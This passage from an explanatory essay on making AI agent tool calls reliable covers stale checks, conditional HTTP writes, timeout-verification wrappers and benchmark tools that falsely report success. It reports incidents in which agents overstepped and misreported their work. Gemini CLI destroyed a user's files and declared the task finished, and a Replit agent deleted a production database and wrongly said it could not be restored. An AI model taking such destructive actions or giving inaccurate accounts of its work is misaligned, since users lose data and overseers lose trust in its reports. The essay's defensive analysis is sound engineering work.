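They then read the reference solution to each task. They labelled a task vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it staying the same. Of the 66 tasks, 56 were vulnerable. A change between the two calls could make the later call wrong, but the label does not measure how often such changes happen.

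Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures, mainly with GPT-4o, an older model:

- Prompt rewriting. A model rewords the user's request so that the agent acts in a single step or checks again just before it acts. The number of tasks with vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring. GPT-4o reads the descriptions of the tools and lists the pairs that could form a check and a later use. A monitor then stops the agent when it is about to complete such a pair. It detected 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14 per cent of those in the agent's own plans.
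- Tool fusing. The harness merges a listed pair into one tool, which makes both calls without going back to the model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between the calls from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent. That is about three runs in 66, too few to establish much. The 12 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83 per cent of the tasks, and Lilienthal and Hong do not explain the difference. Perhaps the 12 per cent counts only what the monitor detected, since 14 per cent of 55 is about eight runs, or 12 per cent of 66. If so, far more than 8 per cent of the runs were still vulnerable at the end.

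The shorter gap is the clearest result, but its value depends on the threat. With one random change a day, the chance of a change within 1.7 seconds is only 0.002 per cent, so fusing two calls prevents few accidents. It helps more against an attacker who has to act between them.

Fusing also has a drawback, because the model no longer reads the first result before the second call runs. If the agent looks up the recent users of orders_copy to decide whether to drop it, the fused tool must apply a fixed rule instead. Lilienthal and Hong describe fused calls as atomic, meaning indivisible, but another program could still change the system during the remaining 0.07 seconds unless the server prevents it.

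### How a conditional write closes the gap

In a conditional write, the system that makes the change also does the check. Suppose that the company manages its databases through a web service, which keeps a record of each database and its registered users. To delete a database, a program sends the service a delete request for the record. HTTP, the protocol that web services use, has a standard way to attach a condition to such a request:

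1. At 10.00 the harness reads the record for orders_copy, which lists no users. The service sends a version label with it, "7", in a header called ETag.
2. At 10.04 the billing team registers its invoicing service as a user of orders_copy. The service saves the change and gives the record the label "8".
3. At 10.10 the harness sends the delete request with the header If-Match: "7". This tells the service to go ahead only if the label is still "7".
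4. The service compares the two labels, deletes nothing and returns error 412, "Precondition Failed".
5. The harness reads the record again, finds the invoicing service and blocks the drop.

The service has to compare the labels and delete the database in one indivisible step, so that nobody can change the record in between. Then the age of the first answer no longer matters. The harness could wait all night for the owner's approval and still send the request with the label "7".

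If the harness had left out the header, the service would have deleted the database in step 4. A company can configure the service to reject any delete request that has no condition, and HTTP has an error code for this (428, "Precondition Required").

Databases can do the same for a single row. The command "UPDATE customers SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 5 AND version = 7" changes nothing if the row is now at version 8. The database then reports zero changed rows rather than an error, so a harness that ignores the row count will treat the command as successful.

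A condition detects only changes to the record. If the billing team had connected its service to orders_copy without registering it, the label would still be "7" and the deletion would go through. A mistake that was already in the record at 10.00 would also go undetected, because the label doesn't show whether the record was correct.

The server must also be able to check the condition. Suppose a harness should pay a supplier only if the warehouse has received the goods. The payment provider has no access to the warehouse's records, so the harness's only option is to query the warehouse immediately before it pays. With an email, there is usually nothing to compare. A version label can also cause false alarms, because it changes whenever anyone edits the record, even to correct a spelling mistake, but the harness then needs only one more read.

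Finally, a tool may not enforce the conditions in its description. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the descriptions of simulated tools in four benchmarks with what the code did. One tool adds data to a customer's mobile phone plan. Its description states that the line must be active, but the code that enforced this had been disabled. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called the tool for a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes and billed the customer $80. A company that relies on a built-in check should test it at least once with a request that ought to fail.

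### The Gemini CLI incident

A change can also fail without the agent noticing. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at a cybersecurity firm, reported losing files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July 2025 and treats it as an unconfirmed user report.

Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), which summarises his analysis, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename a folder while working inside it. It proposed to create the new folder and then move the files there.

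The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one at a time. When the destination of a move doesn't exist, Windows renames the file to the destination's name. Suppose the files were a.txt, b.txt and c.txt and the missing folder was called "project". The first move would rename a.txt to "project". The second would overwrite that file with b.txt, and the third would overwrite it again with c.txt. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which quotes a report in Mashable, also states that only the last file survived.

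Some of this remains uncertain. According to Microsoft's documentation, PowerShell's Move-Item command would also rename the first file, but the next move would fail with an error because a file of that name already exists. The older "move" command can overwrite files, but Microsoft says it normally asks for confirmation unless a batch script runs it. Gupta's explanation can therefore be correct only if Gemini CLI ran the moves in a way that skipped this confirmation. The agent wrote only that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently", which was a guess made afterwards.

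Gupta's main criticism was that the agent never read the disk after its first command to confirm that the folder existed. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation*, a blog post about recovering from agents' mistakes, that the agent did make a later check. After the moves, it listed the old folder's contents, found none and declared this part of the work finished.

But the old folder would be empty whether the files had arrived safely or overwritten one another. A postcondition is a fact that should hold once an action has taken effect, and a useful one must be false if the action went wrong. The agent should have checked that the new folder existed and contained as many files as the old one had.

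By then, it would have been too late to save the files. The agent needed to check that the new folder existed after running the command to create it and before moving any files. The postcondition of one step is often a precondition of the next, so a single query can check both.

When Gupta asked the agent to undo its work, it tried to move the files back from the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly doubts that an agent in this position should attempt a repair, because it would be working from the same false belief that caused the damage.

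### Calls that time out after taking effect

Sometimes a tool returns no usable answer. Suppose the harness sends a payment provider a request to pay an invoice, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The provider may never have received the request, or it may have paid the invoice and the reply was lost. Repeating the call would fix the problem in the first case but pay the invoice twice in the second.

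Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper around the tools that checks before it repeats a call:

1. If the tool reports success or a definite failure, the wrapper accepts the report.
2. If the call times out or the result is otherwise unclear, the wrapper waits a moment and then queries the system for the postcondition.
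3. If the postcondition holds, the wrapper reports success and does not repeat the call.
4. If the answer is inconclusive, it waits and tries again.
5. If the postcondition does not hold, it repeats the call.

The postcondition has to cover the whole effect. For a new invoice, the wrapper checks that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount. If it checked only for the row, it would accept an invoice saved without an amount.

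Each attempt also carries an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the wrapper repeats a call. A payment provider that supports such keys recognises the second request as a repeat and does not pay again. If the provider does not support them, the wrapper can rely only on the postcondition check.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues ran an agent based on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, in a simulated environment with random faults. One task was to create and activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. At the highest of three fault levels, a call had a 35 per cent chance of timing out after the agent sent it. The researchers ran each version of the agent 25 times per setting.

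| Task and fault level | Tasks completed, no check | Tasks completed, with wrapper | Runs with a duplicate, no check | Runs with a duplicate, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

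Without the check, the agent completed nearly all the invoice tasks, but at the highest fault level it repeated an action in three-quarters of the runs.

The comparison favors the wrapper because the researchers instructed the other agent to repeat failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. An ordinary agent might be more careful. The samples are also small. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe the fall in duplicates as significant in every setting, but their own results for the customer task narrowly miss the usual threshold at the low and medium levels (p = 0.050 and 0.062).

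The remaining duplicates are puzzling, since a server that honours idempotency keys should carry out each action only once. Either the simulated tools did not fully support the keys or some repeated calls carried new ones. The harness can cause the second problem if it recomputes the key for each attempt. The researchers compute the key partly from the time, rounded to an interval, so the key may change within a few seconds. Saving the first key and reusing it is safer.

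In a separate run of the customer task, the researchers tried a version that checked but never repeated a call. It completed about 80 per cent of the tasks, with duplicates in 20 per cent of the runs. The full wrapper completed 72 per cent, with duplicates in 28 per cent of the runs, and the agent without checks completed 58 per cent, with duplicates in 42 per cent. So most of the benefit came from the check, and repeating calls may have done harm.

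One likely reason is that a query can come too early. Many large services keep several copies of their data, and a change takes time to reach all of them. If the harness queries a copy that has not yet received the record of the payment, the answer is "not paid", and the harness pays again. An answer can therefore be out of date when it arrives, as well as going out of date soon afterwards. Where the service allows it, the harness should read from the copy that accepted the change. Otherwise it should treat "not paid" as inconclusive until the usual delay has passed.

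The published procedure stops after the last repeated call without checking whether that call worked. It also accepts every report of success immediately, although Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues themselves warn that a service can report success after saving only part of a change.

### False reports of success

MedAgentBench, a test of agents that work with simulated patient records, was the clearest case in the audit by Bellibatlu and colleagues of a tool that did not do what it reported. When an agent sends a change to a patient's record, such as a drug order, the harness checks that the request has a valid format. It then replies that the system has "accepted and executed" the request "successfully", but no code in the benchmark changes the record.

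The benchmark's developers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but the agent gets no hint of it, and the grading program relies on the same success message. Of the 300 tasks, 150 require a change. The program grades 60 of these from the agent's transcript alone. For the other 90, it also checks the live records, but it still uses the transcript as evidence of the change and never reads the changed record back.

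The developers tested twelve models on these 150 tasks and reported success rates of up to 71.33 per cent. The rates measure whether an agent sent the right request, but no record changed in any run. The benchmark also gives an agent no credit for confirming its work. An agent that read the patient's record after ordering a drug would find no order and might reasonably report a failure or send the request again.

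Some tools in AgentDojo have smaller faults of this kind. The tool that reserves a rental car repeats the requested end time in its confirmation message but never stores it. The tool that edits a scheduled payment can switch on monthly repetition but ignores a request to switch it off, and it returns a message that the payment is updated either way. An agent could not detect these faults from the messages. It would have to fetch the reservation or the payment with a separate call.

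Of AgentDojo's 25 tools that change something, at least 5 did not do everything in their descriptions. All the tools in the audit are simulations written for tests, so this doesn't estimate how often commercial services misreport. It does affect how far we can trust such benchmarks to reward agents that confirm their work. In a real clinic, a missing drug order would matter a great deal, so finding it is worth one more read.

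### Why confirmation cannot replace the earlier query

Suppose the agent drops orders_copy without running a query first, then carefully confirms the effect. The server no longer lists the database, and the disk has 240 gigabytes more free space. Every postcondition in the plan holds, and the agent can truthfully tell the user that the work is done, even though the billing team has lost its invoices.

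These checks confirm only that the deletion took place. To detect the damage, the harness would need to check a different postcondition, such as that every service still works. That check would not fail until 2.14 the next morning, when the invoicing service tried to connect. Whether detecting the damage then helps depends on what the company can still undo.

The earlier decision rule put the average loss from an unchecked drop at $1,100, from a 0.55 per cent chance of losing $200,000. Let R be the cost of repairing the damage, and d the chance that someone discovers it while a repair is still possible. If the harness acts first and checks afterwards, the average loss is

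p × (d × R + (1 − d) × L).

With a working backup that costs $500 to restore and a 99 per cent chance of timely discovery, the average loss is 0.0055 × (0.99 × $500 + 0.01 × $200,000), or about $14. Without a backup, the repair costs as much as the loss itself (R = L), so the average loss is $1,100 again and confirmation saves nothing, however accurate it is.

A company can often take a reversible step before an irreversible one. The harness could block all connections to orders_copy for a month before it drops the database. The invoicing service would fail on the first night, somebody would complain, and the harness could restore access with the invoices intact. Confirming the effect of the block can reveal much of what a prior query would, as well as uses of the database that no query would have found. But the user would have to wait for the disk space, and a service that runs once a year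 would still go unnoticed.

Other actions have no such preliminary step. Vanlightly points out that nobody can unread an email. Rashidi describes a sandbox that can reverse an agent's actions in groups, and its developers report that every reversal in their tests succeeded. But a sandbox can restore only what is inside it, so it can't recall a message that has already reached a client.

Whether a step is reversible is also a fact about the system, and an agent can be wrong about it. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin's production database and told him he could not restore it. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried anyway and got his data back. Alexey Grigorev had the opposite experience with his snapshots. If the plan to drop orders_copy relies on a backup, the harness has to test that backup first.
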